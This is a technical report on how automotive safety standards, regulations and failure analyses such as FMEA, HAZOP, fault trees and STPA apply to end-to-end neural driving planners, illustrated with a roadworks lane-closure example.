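People outside the development team assemble the verification data, which includes conditions that human drivers find difficult, such as fog combined with a partly hidden sign in low light. The selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. Hawkins wants the model to detect stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, so engineers would still have to relate that haze level to visibility on a real road.

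### When the AI system does all the driving

An end-to-end model makes each of these steps harder. The vehicle-level analysis would assign the whole safety goal, "leave the closed lane or stop before the first cone", to one network. Engineers could not turn that goal into a simple error rate per frame. A stop sign is either present or absent, but a car can handle a lane closure safely by changing lanes early, changing lanes later or braking, so a path that differs from the recorded human one may be just as safe. Engineers therefore need to verify the planner with closed-loop tests and show that their simulator is realistic enough.

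The input space also grows from the appearance of one object to the whole ODD. If engineers add five types of lane marker, four closure layouts and three traffic densities to Hawkins's features, the 1,728 combinations become 103,680 for roadworks alone. Developers could not collect examples of them all, so they have to explain in their argument why a sample is enough.

An end-to-end planner also has fewer surrounding components to compensate for its errors. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report known weaknesses to the team responsible for the surrounding system. In the stop-sign example, that team could add location data to estimate whether a sign is likely at that point. For an end-to-end planner, the surrounding system may be little more than a checker, the brakes and steering, and limits on the ODD. If the planner handles barrels badly, the developer can retrain it, add a checker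 that recognises barrels or keep the car away from roadworks.

The specification gives detailed guidance on deriving requirements only for supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct answer. A planner trained by reinforcement learning in simulation also takes its behaviour from the reward formula and the simulated traffic. The developer would need to write requirements for both and check them as carefully as Hawkins checks the images.

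### Safety arguments for the whole vehicle

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It combines functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity in one process, with criteria for acceptable risk and a safety case for the complete automated driving system. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but only for malfunctions. Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so it is the most direct link in the ISO documents between the vehicle's safety goals and the requirements for a learned planner.

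UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It first appeared in 2020, and a third edition followed in 2023. The standard requires a safety case but leaves the design and the development process to the developer. Long lists of topics, including machine learning, maintenance and misuse, prompt the developer to address each risk or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then reviews the safety case.

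UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For a claim that the car recognises lane closures from at least 180 metres, an indicator could count late recognitions across the fleet. Too many would disprove the claim even if no car had crashed.

UL 4600's safety case approach suits end-to-end models because it does not require the system to be divisible into conventional software units. But the standard sets no numerical level of acceptable safety, so the assessment depends heavily on the quality of the safety argument and on the assessor's ability to find its gaps.

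### The UN regulation of June 2026

ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but government rules determine whether a manufacturer may sell the vehicle. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the forum passed identical requirements under two international agreements, from 1958 and 1998. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

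After the vote, members of the 1958 agreement have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the draft, Regulation No. 185, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). It takes effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. Countries under the 1998 agreement must start their own process for adopting the parallel rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, but can decline to adopt them if they explain why.

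The draft regulation requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). At the roadworks, such a driver would see the signs and leave the lane in good time. A regulator can apply this benchmark to any kind of software, but "competent and careful" still needs a measurable definition. Under a proposal for the accompanying guidance document, each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the benchmark.

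NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the main contents of the draft. Manufacturers need a safety management system, which is the organisation's set of processes for controlling risk throughout development and use. They must submit a safety case, show that their test environment is credible and monitor the vehicles after release. Testing combines simulation, tracks and public roads. The list doesn't name a method of hazard identification, such as a fault tree or STPA, but a manufacturer must identify the hazards before it can credibly argue that there is no unreasonable risk.

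Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. This makes sense for a neural planner, because a developer could train a model to pass a fixed set of track tests and it might still fail at an unfamiliar road closure. But it also makes regulators depend heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence, so they will need enough expertise to challenge it.

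The rules apply to automated driving whether or not the planner is learned. They do not cover driver assistance, which includes the supervised systems that make up most end-to-end driving in customers' cars today. The draft contained a statement on the use of AI, and industry groups asked for clarification of it in December 2025. Requirements specific to end-to-end models are still under discussion.

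In October 2026, Japan proposed a way to develop such requirements. According to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how an end-to-end model makes decisions, that the model's behaviour may be hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of a crash. Japan wants the working group to identify the main issues, discuss possible requirements and then amend the rules. The topic is on the agenda for the group's 7–11 December meeting. At least two rounds of amendments should follow, with the final drafts due by January 2029.

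Other proposals from the October meeting would also affect end-to-end systems. The European Commission suggested an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such failures are a particular concern when all cars run the same weights, because a retrained model that handles cones badly will do so in every car. The United Kingdom discussed approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier such as Wayve could then avoid a full assessment for every car model, but it might be unclear whether the supplier or the car maker was legally responsible for a failure.

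The Commission also presented research on indicators that could reveal danger before a crash, based on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These results are useful for ordinary traffic, but distance to the vehicle ahead would not warn of a car driving towards cones on an empty road.

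### China's mandatory standard

China's safety standard GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not automated parking, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must maintain safety assurance throughout the product's life and test the system in simulation, on test sites and on public roads. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

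The standard has much in common with the UN rules. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. One difference is the weight the standard gives to common tests. An engineer at a Chinese testing organisation told the Shanghai Securities News, in an interview republished in Xinhuanet's *自动驾驶汽车迎来安全新标尺* (2026), that the standard replaces companies' own test rules with a shared baseline. This makes systems easier to compare, though developers may also concentrate on the published tests.

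Reports on the standard describe no specific method for hazard identification and no separate requirements for neural planners. Li Jun, a Tsinghua University professor who studies automated driving safety, says manufacturers will need a complete safety argument because a few tests will no longer be enough. He says the industry's unsolved problems include how to make AI algorithms and their decisions verifiable, how to show that the remaining risk is acceptable to ordinary people, and how to keep reducing the number of unknown dangerous situations. Manufacturers therefore have to meet the standard before researchers agree on how to verify the planner.

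### Whether AI needs separate rules

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that current research, standards and regulation separate AI problems too strictly from other problems. The paper, whose contributors include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, attributes much of the difficulty to the open world in which the car drives. Nobody can list every possible roadworks layout in advance, whether the car uses a neural planner or a program with thousands of hand-written rules.

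The separation is harder to apply because the EU's AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800 define AI differently. The Act's definition is so broad that it may include a complex rule-based program, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 covers models that human knowledge does not completely define. An end-to-end planner is AI under both definitions. A hand-written checker beside it might be AI only under the Act, even though the planner and checker work together to prevent the same hazard.

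Nolte and colleagues propose analysing the car's behaviour before its technology. In their example, a car passes parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is driving too fast to stop in time, whatever software controls the car. In a SOTIF analysis, engineers then find that the specification does not mention hidden areas where a pedestrian might be. If the software is learned, the training set must therefore contain labelled hidden areas. In the roadworks example, the same reasoning could lead from "drives into a closed lane" to a requirement that the training set include closures marked with barrels.

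The method gives developers a good reason to collect those examples, but it does not show that the planner learns the right response from them. A model trained only to imitate human paths may not use labels for hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues accept that AI brings its own problems, such as outputs that change sharply after a small change in the input. They describe their example as hypothetical and call for more research on how safety measures for the vehicle relate to performance scores for the AI. They write that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to make that connection but does not give a specific method.

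The argument for separate rules is that learned systems get their behaviour from training data. Ullrich and colleagues argue that some of a developer's assumptions are present only in that data, so engineers have to use data to check them too. One method is to monitor whether inputs on the road still resemble those from training. Ullrich and colleagues also found that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in their treatment of data and the lifecycle. They wrote this a month before the publication of ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses part of the criticism in its clauses on both subjects.

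These positions are compatible. The hazard analysis can be the same for every kind of software, because the car must leave the closed lane whatever software it runs, but the evidence has to differ because retraining can unintentionally change behaviour.

The UN forum is also considering separate guidance. Its AI group is preparing a reference document that mentions end-to-end driving and describes risks from specification to monitoring in use. A formal version is due in June 2027. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to cover data, model development, testing and changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Regulators would audit these processes and would not have to reapprove the model after every update.

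Auditing a company's process instead of approving each new version of its software would be a considerable change. In 2022, the car makers' association OICA supported the working party's view that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Auditing the process is more practical for a company that retrains its planner every few weeks, but a well-run process can still produce a worse model, so regulators would also need to see test results for the new version.

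### Coverage compared

In the table, "general duty" means that the manufacturer must control the risk but can choose how. The entries for GB 44721 are based on published accounts of its requirements. None of the frameworks includes an established way to show from a network's weights that it will respond safely to roadworks.

| Framework | Hardware faults | Functional insufficiencies | Training data | Training process | Network internals | Whole-vehicle argument | Software updates |
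|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Yes | No | No | General software rules only | Rules for conventional code | Malfunctions only | Change management |
| ISO 21448 | No | Yes | Limited guidance | Limited guidance | No | SOTIF only | Field monitoring |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Through ISO 26262 | Yes, for the AI system | Yes | Yes | Where practicable | No, AI system only | Retraining and re-approval |
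| ISO/TS 5083 | Through ISO 26262 | Through ISO 21448 | Through ISO/PAS 8800 | Through ISO/PAS 8800 | Through ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Monitoring and change control |
| UL 4600 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No set method | Yes | Review of the safety case |
| UN Regulation 185 | General duty | General duty | AI guidance in preparation | AI guidance in preparation | Under discussion | Yes | Mainly through UN Regulation 156 |
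| GB 44721-2026 | General duty | General duty | No specific rule reported | No specific rule reported | No specific rule reported | Lifecycle assurance and tests | General duty |

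## Failure-mode analyses carried out on machine learning

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to analyse the safety of an AI system but leaves the choice of method to them. Most safety engineers already know FMEA, HAZOP and fault tree analysis. Each of these methods needs a list of places where something can go wrong, such as parts, process steps or functions. Researchers have therefore mostly applied them to things around the network that engineers can list, such as the steps of the training process.

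### How FMEA works

The US military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, and Ford later adapted it for cars, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018). A design FMEA covers a product's parts, and a process FMEA covers the steps of making it. The current American standard, SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), applies to products, processes and software.

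Analysts fill in a table with one row for each way a part or step can fail. For a steering motor, the failure mode could be "motor jams", the effect "car cannot leave the closed lane" and the cause "water in the connector". The row leads directly to a repair, which is a better seal.

To decide which rows to deal with first, the team usually gives each one three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how likely the failure is to escape notice, so a high number is bad. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

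RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest numbers.

### Why "wrong path" is too coarse

An equivalent row for an end-to-end model would have the failure mode "the planner outputs a wrong path". The effect is again that the car stays in the closed lane, but the cause column is hard to fill in. Salay and colleagues observed that faults in the network structure, the learning algorithm or the training set all lead to the same type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Engineers cannot work out what to repair from a failure mode that fits every accident.

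A failure-mode analysis can be too coarse to help engineers choose a fix. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) includes a simplified FMEA that lists only three causes of a faulty prediction: "hardware failure", "unstable model" and "improper input". If a car ignored a lane closure marked with barrels, an engineer could attribute the error to either of the last two and still not know whether to record more examples of barrels, correct the labels or change the reward formula.

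Dividing errors into classes can give more detail. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) does this for a pedestrian detector, in a table that links each class of error to a weakness in the model, the cause of that weakness and a countermeasure. For the roadworks, the classes could include "detects the closure too late" and "detects the closure but drives through it". An engineer can tell these apart in a modular model if its object list is reliable, but in a monolithic model both produce the same evidence, a path that runs through the cones.

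The effects column is also hard to fill in, because a path that is harmless on an empty road can kill someone at a roadworks site. Bagschik and colleagues, who analysed a driverless vehicle that shields road crews, found it difficult to identify a representative set of scenes in which to judge the effects. Hawkins reports in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance for the University of York, that FMEA has not proved particularly effective at finding hazards for the whole vehicle, mainly because there are so many situations to consider.

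### Analysing the training pipeline

In *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply a process FMEA to model development. Most of them work at Torc, an American developer of self-driving lorries. They divide development into eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest data, validate data, preprocess data, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it, and analyse feedback from its use. For each step, a template lists possible failures, their causes and known countermeasures. The development team adds the ratings.

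This makes the cause column much easier to fill in. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Krzysztof Pennar, a safety engineer at the company, said he had seen analyses whose only remedy was to improve the training data. He said the team might already have the right recordings, but with systematic errors in the labels. A review of the labelling step could find those errors, but collecting more recordings would not correct them.

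Some of the listed failures matter especially for a neural planner. If the clocks of two sensors differ by a tenth of a second, a car at 120 km/h moves more than three metres between their measurements. In behaviour cloning, a similar timing error between the camera and the recorded steering would pair each image with the wrong action. Schmitt and colleagues recommend time stamps and cross-checks between sensors. They also advise keeping an earlier software release ready for a rollback and not letting the model learn in use, since nobody would have validated what it learned.

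The table follows the roadworks through four of the steps. The failures and countermeasures come from the paper, and the roadworks details are invented.

| Pipeline step | Possible failure | At the roadworks | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | The request is incomplete | The team requests closures marked with cones and forgets barrels | Define the problem clearly and consult people who know the domain |
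| Collect data | The data are insufficient | The fleet records hardly any barrels at night | Sample varied conditions, including rare events |
| Train the model | The model overfits | The model learns the few recorded sites by heart | Cross-validation |
| Validate the model | The test set is unrepresentative or not independent | The test drives come from the same motorways as the training drives | An independent test set and real-world tests |

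Suppose the team rates the shortage of barrels at night, again with invented ratings. Severity is 9 because the car could hit a road crew, occurrence is 4, and detection is 6 because the existing tests also contain few barrels. The risk priority number is 9 × 4 × 6 = 216. The team then sends recording cars to night-time closures, which lowers occurrence to 2, and assembles a separate test set with many barrels, which lowers detection to 3. Severity stays at 9 because a collision would be just as bad, so the new risk priority number is 9 × 2 × 3 = 54.

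Cross-validation, the countermeasure for overfitting, would not have found this problem. Engineers divide the recordings into several parts, train on all but one, test on the part they left out, and repeat this for each part. If the recordings contain hardly any barrels, the part used for testing will contain hardly any either. A model with causal confusion can also pass this test. If it changes lanes only because the cars ahead do so, it will score well on every part in which there are cars ahead.

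Some of the paper's other countermeasures only loosely fit the failure modes they are paired with. For inadequate feature engineering, for instance, the countermeasure is to document how the data were transformed, which helps an engineer trace a mistake later but does not prevent it. Feature engineering means choosing by hand which properties of the data the model receives, but an end-to-end model learns most of these from the pixels. A team that used the template only as a checklist could complete this row without making its planner safer.

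### What changed with use

The 2025 paper was conceptual and left a proof of concept to future work. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports on applications of the method to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. A team that skipped this step could improve every stage of data collection without establishing that driving into a closed lane is a hazard.

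They also added a step for constructing the ground truth or the reward signal, an important addition for end-to-end models because the original eleven steps did not cover either separately. Under imitation learning, the ground truth is the path a human driver took, so a model trained on recordings of drivers who merge at the last moment learns to do the same. Under reinforcement learning, the reward formula sets the penalty for hitting a cone relative to the penalty for losing time.

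The follow-up also introduces new criteria for rating severity, occurrence and detection because the traditional ones proved ambiguous when applied to machine learning. In the barrel example, two teams could both rate occurrence as 4, with one meaning how often data requests are incomplete and the other how often the car meets barrels it does not recognise.

The follow-up also maps the documents that an ML FMEA produces to the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600. It describes the method as "proven" because the method's developers and their partners have applied it. These applications are good evidence that teams can carry out the analysis. Showing that it makes vehicles safer would require comparing models from teams that used it with models from teams that did not.

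### Does a good process produce a safe model?

At the Torc event, Paul Schmitt summarised the idea behind the method: "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". This is reasonable in a factory, where engineers can measure each part against a drawing, but there is no equivalent reference for a planner's weights. Two training runs with the same data could produce one planner that handles barrels well and one that handles them badly, yet both would have the same ML FMEA.

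Werling and colleagues describe a related limit of ISO 26262. Under the standard, engineers are expected to resolve every error they identify, but a perception system always has some errors left. For example, if a car is required to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre, intensive testing will always find cases that violate the requirement. The developer therefore has to measure how often the remaining errors occur, because a list of countermeasures does not include that rate.

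Torc's presenters said repeatedly that the ML FMEA was no "silver bullet" and did not replace hazard analysis. One of them said that, as a safety assessor, he would not be happy with a team that used it alone. Pennar explained that a safety case has to establish whether the model is safe enough and whether the process that produced it was sound. Developers examine the first question in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and the ML FMEA addresses the second. Bodo Seifert of the testing company TÜV Rheinland added that the FMEA does not supply the required rigour, which has to come from analysing the whole system.

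This is a good defence of a limited claim. In one place, the 2025 paper goes further and says the method can address "many if not all" of the activities in the main standards for autonomous vehicles. That is hard to reconcile with the presenters' answers, since those standards also require hazard analysis and vehicle tests.

### The trouble with priority numbers

The risk priority number has a mathematical flaw that predates its use in machine learning. Its three ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) concludes that multiplying such ratings is therefore invalid. The fall from 216 to 54 in the barrel example does not mean that the risk fell by three quarters.

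The products are also unevenly spread. Only 120 different numbers between 1 and 1,000 can occur, and the largest below 1,000 is 900. Very different failures can share a number. A minor fault in ride comfort with ratings of 3, 9 and 8 scores 216, the same as the shortage of barrels that could kill a road crew. Small disagreements over ratings can also change the score considerably. An occurrence rating of 5 instead of 4 would raise the barrel score from 216 to 270.

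Shebl and colleagues also tested whether FMEA teams find the failures that actually happen. They compared two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with 22 incidents from the hospitals' database. The teams had identified the types of failure behind 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. The sample is small, and hospital staff do not report every incident. But a machine learning team also relies on its members' experience to fill in the FMEA table, and any failure they leave out gets no priority number.

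Torc argues that the number only helps a team compare estimated risks, alongside a proper hazard analysis. A team using it this way can reduce the problem by reviewing every high-severity row, whatever its product. It can also tie the ratings to measured frequencies, as the medical FMEA does for occurrence with a scale from less than 0.01% to more than 5%. This makes the ratings clearer, but their product still doesn't measure risk.

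### Guide words for a planned path

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and combines properties of that function with guide words such as "no", "more" or "late". Each combination describes a possible deviation from what the designers intended, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and countermeasures. In a chemical plant, combining "no" with "flow" gives "no flow", which a blocked pipe could cause.

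This method works well on a planned path because engineers can describe what a good path would do without knowing how the network produced it. The deviations below are illustrative.

| Guide word | Deviation at the roadworks |
|---|---|
| No | The planner outputs no new path, and the car continues on the old one |
| Less | The path covers only the next 67 metres, although the car needs about 172 metres to stop |
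| More | The car crosses two lanes instead of one |
| Early | The lane change begins while a lorry is alongside |
| Late | The lane change begins 40 metres before the first cone |
| Part of | The car leaves the lane only halfway and hits the cones with one side |
| Other than | The car follows a works vehicle through a gap in the cones |

Each row can become a closed-loop test, which makes the list more useful than "wrong path". But the rows don't explain why the planner would behave this way, and someone has to choose the scenes. Hawkins describes HAZOP and STPA as the two most common techniques for hazard analysis in autonomous driving, but notes that there is little guidance on how to interpret the guide words. The lists can also become long. In one analysis of a lane-centring system, engineers applied seven guide words to 24 component functions and found 113 hazardous malfunctions. A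 monolithic model would have far fewer functions to analyse, so the analysis would be less detailed.

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) try to find the causes of failures by analysing the system at three levels. Their example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. At the system level, the nodes are items such as hardware and data transmission. "No action" at this level could mean that the sensor data never arrive and the robot drifts off course. One countermeasure is a second, acoustic guidance system.

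The middle level covers the machine learning lifecycle, including data collection and labelling, so it overlaps with the ML FMEA. Some guide words need a new meaning at this level. "Less", which could mean too little water in a chemical plant, means too little data in data collection. Qi and colleagues also add words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for data that an attacker has altered. A wrong label can lead to low prediction accuracy, and they suggest a sanity check of the labels.

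At the lowest level, the nodes are parts of the network itself. In a network with up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger network, the analysts group layers into blocks by function. The object detector has blocks for extracting features and detecting objects. If the features are imprecise, the suggested cause is too few layers and the remedy is a deeper network. This is general advice on network design, and an engineer would still need experiments to find out whether too few layers caused a particular failure.

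An end-to-end planner makes this level even harder. HAZOP defines a deviation by comparison with the design intent, and nobody intended any particular value for an embedding. A team can discuss what "less" means for the distance to a cone, but not for the 83rd number in a vector whose role was learned in training. The underwater study covers only perception, so it does not test this case, although the robot's project also used deep reinforcement learning for motion planning.

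The links between the levels are also tentative. Qi and colleagues suggest that when deviations on two levels share a guide word, the higher-level deviation may be the main reason for the lower-level one. For example, "no action" on the system level could help to explain "no localisation" on the lifecycle level. They admit that experts choose guide words subjectively and may use different ones for the same cause. As an alternative, they sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects causes and effects with conditional probabilities. They use illustrative probabilities and leave the network's practical use as an open challenge.

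### Fault trees without parts

In a fault tree, gates connect the unwanted event at the top to basic events at the bottom, which are not broken down further. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one. If two events are independent and have probabilities p and q, an AND gate gives a probability of pq and an OR gate gives p + q − pq. Nicoletti, Lopuhaa and colleagues (2023) note in *PFL* that US regulators for aviation and nuclear power require fault trees.

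In a conventional stack, the top event of a fault tree could be "the car drives into the closed lane". This happens if perception misses the closure or the planner fails to respond to a detected one. Perception misses the closure only if the camera and the lidar both miss the cones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor independently misses the cones once in 1,000 closures and the planner fails to respond to a detected closure once in 100,000. The AND gate gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, and the OR gate gives about 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The planner causes about ten times as many failures as the sensors, so engineers should work on it first.

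Fault trees have limits even for ordinary machines. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023) point out in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* that experts build most trees by hand, that suitable data are hard to collect and that basic events are not always independent. They add that AND and OR gates cannot always express how a system fails.

These problems are much worse inside a jointly trained network. A basic event in a fault tree must either happen or not happen, as when a wire breaks. When the planner drives into the cones, every layer has calculated correctly, so there is no broken part to enter as a basic event. Marc Zeller of Siemens gives a general reason in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*: AI systems are hard to divide into functional blocks that people can understand.

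Fault-tree gates are just as hard to define inside a neural network, where many signals contribute to the planned path by amounts that depend on the scene. A weak response to the cones might be enough when the cars ahead are also changing lanes, but not on an empty road, so neither an AND gate nor an OR gate would be right in both scenes. The signals also come from shared weights, so an engineer could not simply multiply their failure probabilities even if the gates were right.

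Engineers can include a neural network in a fault tree by treating the whole network as one basic event. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) does this for a braking component and a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data. The car misses a necessary stop only if both fail, which is an AND gate. It brakes unnecessarily if either one raises a false alarm, which is an OR gate. As a hypothetical example, if the braking component misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the detector fails to flag one in ten of those, the car misses one in 10,000. But if the detector raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes, the car brakes unnecessarily in at least 1% of them. This example leaves out late results, which the paper's tree includes.

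The paper assumes that the two components give independent results when both finish on time. This assumption would need separate testing for an end-to-end planner and its checker, because both may have learned from the same recordings. The tree also needs a failure probability for the planner as a whole. Engineers can only get this by testing the planner at many closures, and they would have to measure it again after every retraining.

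## Control-loop analyses carried out on end-to-end driving

In a fault tree, an end-to-end planner appears as one basic event because nobody can list the parts inside it that might fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not need such a list. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, so it starts from the controller's commands. Since an end-to-end model gives commands, an analyst can start without examining the network's internals. The analyst must later explain why the model would give a bad command, which is difficult.

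### The roadworks as a control problem

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into five steps. The analyst first defines the accidents and hazards, in this case injury to the road crew and a car driving towards a closed lane. The second step is to draw the control structure, with arrows for commands in one direction and feedback in the other. In the simplest diagram of an end-to-end car, the whole model is one controller. It sends a path to the steering and brakes, and the cameras and speed sensors report the result. A Level 2 car has a second controller, the driver, who can override the model and gets feedback through the windscreen and dashboard.

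In the third step, the analyst works out when each command would lead to a hazard. STPA has four types of unsafe control action. The roadworks entries below are illustrations.

| Type | Lane change | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The car stays in the closed lane | The next lane is full, and the car does not slow down |
| The controller gives the command, and this causes a hazard | The car moves over while a lorry is alongside | The car brakes hard in an open lane with a lorry close behind |
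| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves over first and only then slows to the speed of the traffic there | Braking at 4 m/s² starts 100 metres before the first cone, and the car reaches it at over 60 km/h |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The car straightens up with two wheels still in the closed lane | The car releases the brakes at 40 km/h with the cones still ahead |

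According to Qi and colleagues, the STPA handbook treats the four types as covering every way a command can be wrong. The analyst still has to identify the situations in which a command is wrong, and will miss the case of a lorry alongside if they don't think of it.

An analyst can turn each cell into a constraint, such as "The model shall not command a lane change while a vehicle is alongside". A test team can check this in closed-loop simulation, so the first three steps are useful for any end-to-end model, including a monolithic one.

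In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causal scenarios, and in the fifth, engineers write requirements to prevent them. Some scenarios begin with a correct command that the car does not carry out. Engineers at the Chinese car maker BYD give an example in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The automated driving controller steers to one side while the stability control brakes individual wheels and turns the car the other way. Both systems work as designed, so an engineer who examined them separately could easily miss the conflict.

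The remaining scenarios explain why the controller gave an unsafe command. The feedback may be wrong or late, the control algorithm may be flawed, or the controller may have a wrong process model, which is its internal picture of the thing it controls. In a conventional planner, the process model is a set of named variables. If the log contains "left lane open: yes" while cones were blocking that lane, the analyst has found the cause. A monolithic end-to-end model has no such variable, so the analyst can suspect a wrong process model but cannot confirm it by reading the log.

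### Where a single controller ends the analysis

One of the unsafe control actions BYD's engineers identified is that the controller gives no steering command when the car needs to steer in automated mode. They found more than ten possible causes, including a power failure, a worn camera lens, strong backlight, wrong navigation data and an attacker who alters the sensor data.

Most of these causes lead to requirements that an engineer can build and check. For example, the power failure requires two independent power supplies. But when the cause is a defect in the decision-making model due to insufficient training data, the requirement is "sufficient training", followed by closed-loop tests until the unknown scenarios are at an acceptable level. This requirement would apply to any learned planner, and the data team cannot use it to work out which recordings are missing.

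Dividing the controller by the type of decision it makes can take the analysis further. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, use three controllers for a Level 3 motorway pilot from the Chinese car maker FAW. A strategic controller decides whether to continue the trip, a tactical controller chooses the manoeuvre and the path, and an operational controller follows that path. At the roadworks, the first would decide whether the car should hand over or stop, the second would pick a gap in the next lane, and the third would steer into it.

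The division into strategic, tactical and operational controllers lists responsibilities clearly, but it does not show what happens inside the network. An end-to-end planner both chooses the gap and plans the path into it, so it would be the entire tactical controller. Yang and colleagues call this controller the most safety-critical at Level 3, but their reported totals of 13 hazards and 24 control flows cover only the strategic and operational controllers.

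Qi and colleagues searched for work that applied STPA to systems with learned components. They found 144 papers and kept 31 after removing duplicates and papers that only mentioned the method in passing. Eleven of the 31 deal with autonomous road vehicles. Only two, from 2018 and 2020, modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none analysed anything smaller than a whole component.

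For ordinary software, a control diagram of the car on the road is usually enough, because engineers understand the specification and the code behind each component. In a learned component, the cause of a bad command may lie in the training recordings, the reward formula or the design of the network, all of which such a diagram leaves out.

### DeepSTPA: adding the developers and the layers

Qi and colleagues proposed an extension called DeepSTPA, which adds the training lifecycle and the inside of the network to the diagram. In the training lifecycle, developers become controllers whose commands include the reward formula and the training settings, and the test results are their feedback. This fits the logic of STPA well, because a developer who sets a penalty for hitting cones does influence the car's behaviour, although months in advance. Inside the network, each layer passes a result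 to the next.

Their example is an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. It uses a deep Q-network, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a that is possible in the current situation s. The value is the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action, and the system picks the action with the highest estimate. The analysis gives five unsafe control actions:

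- The developers design an incomplete reward function, for instance one that leaves out a secondary goal.
- The developers choose wrong training settings.
- The braking component does not give the correct signal.
- A layer that extracts features from the input uses too large a window or moves it in steps that are too big, so it loses information.
- The estimated values differ from the true ones.

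Ordinary STPA would find the third of these, and the others come from the enlarged diagram. To illustrate the last one with invented numbers, suppose braking is really worth −2 points and driving on is worth −50 because it ends in a collision. If the network estimates −5 for braking and −4 for driving on, it drives on.

Qi and colleagues name four possible causes of this last error and give a requirement for each. The model may generalise poorly to new situations, so training must use artificially varied data. It may have explored too few alternatives in training, so it must balance exploration against the use of known good actions. It may need more examples than it received, so training must replay past experiences. The reward may have come too rarely to learn from, so training must add intermediate rewards.

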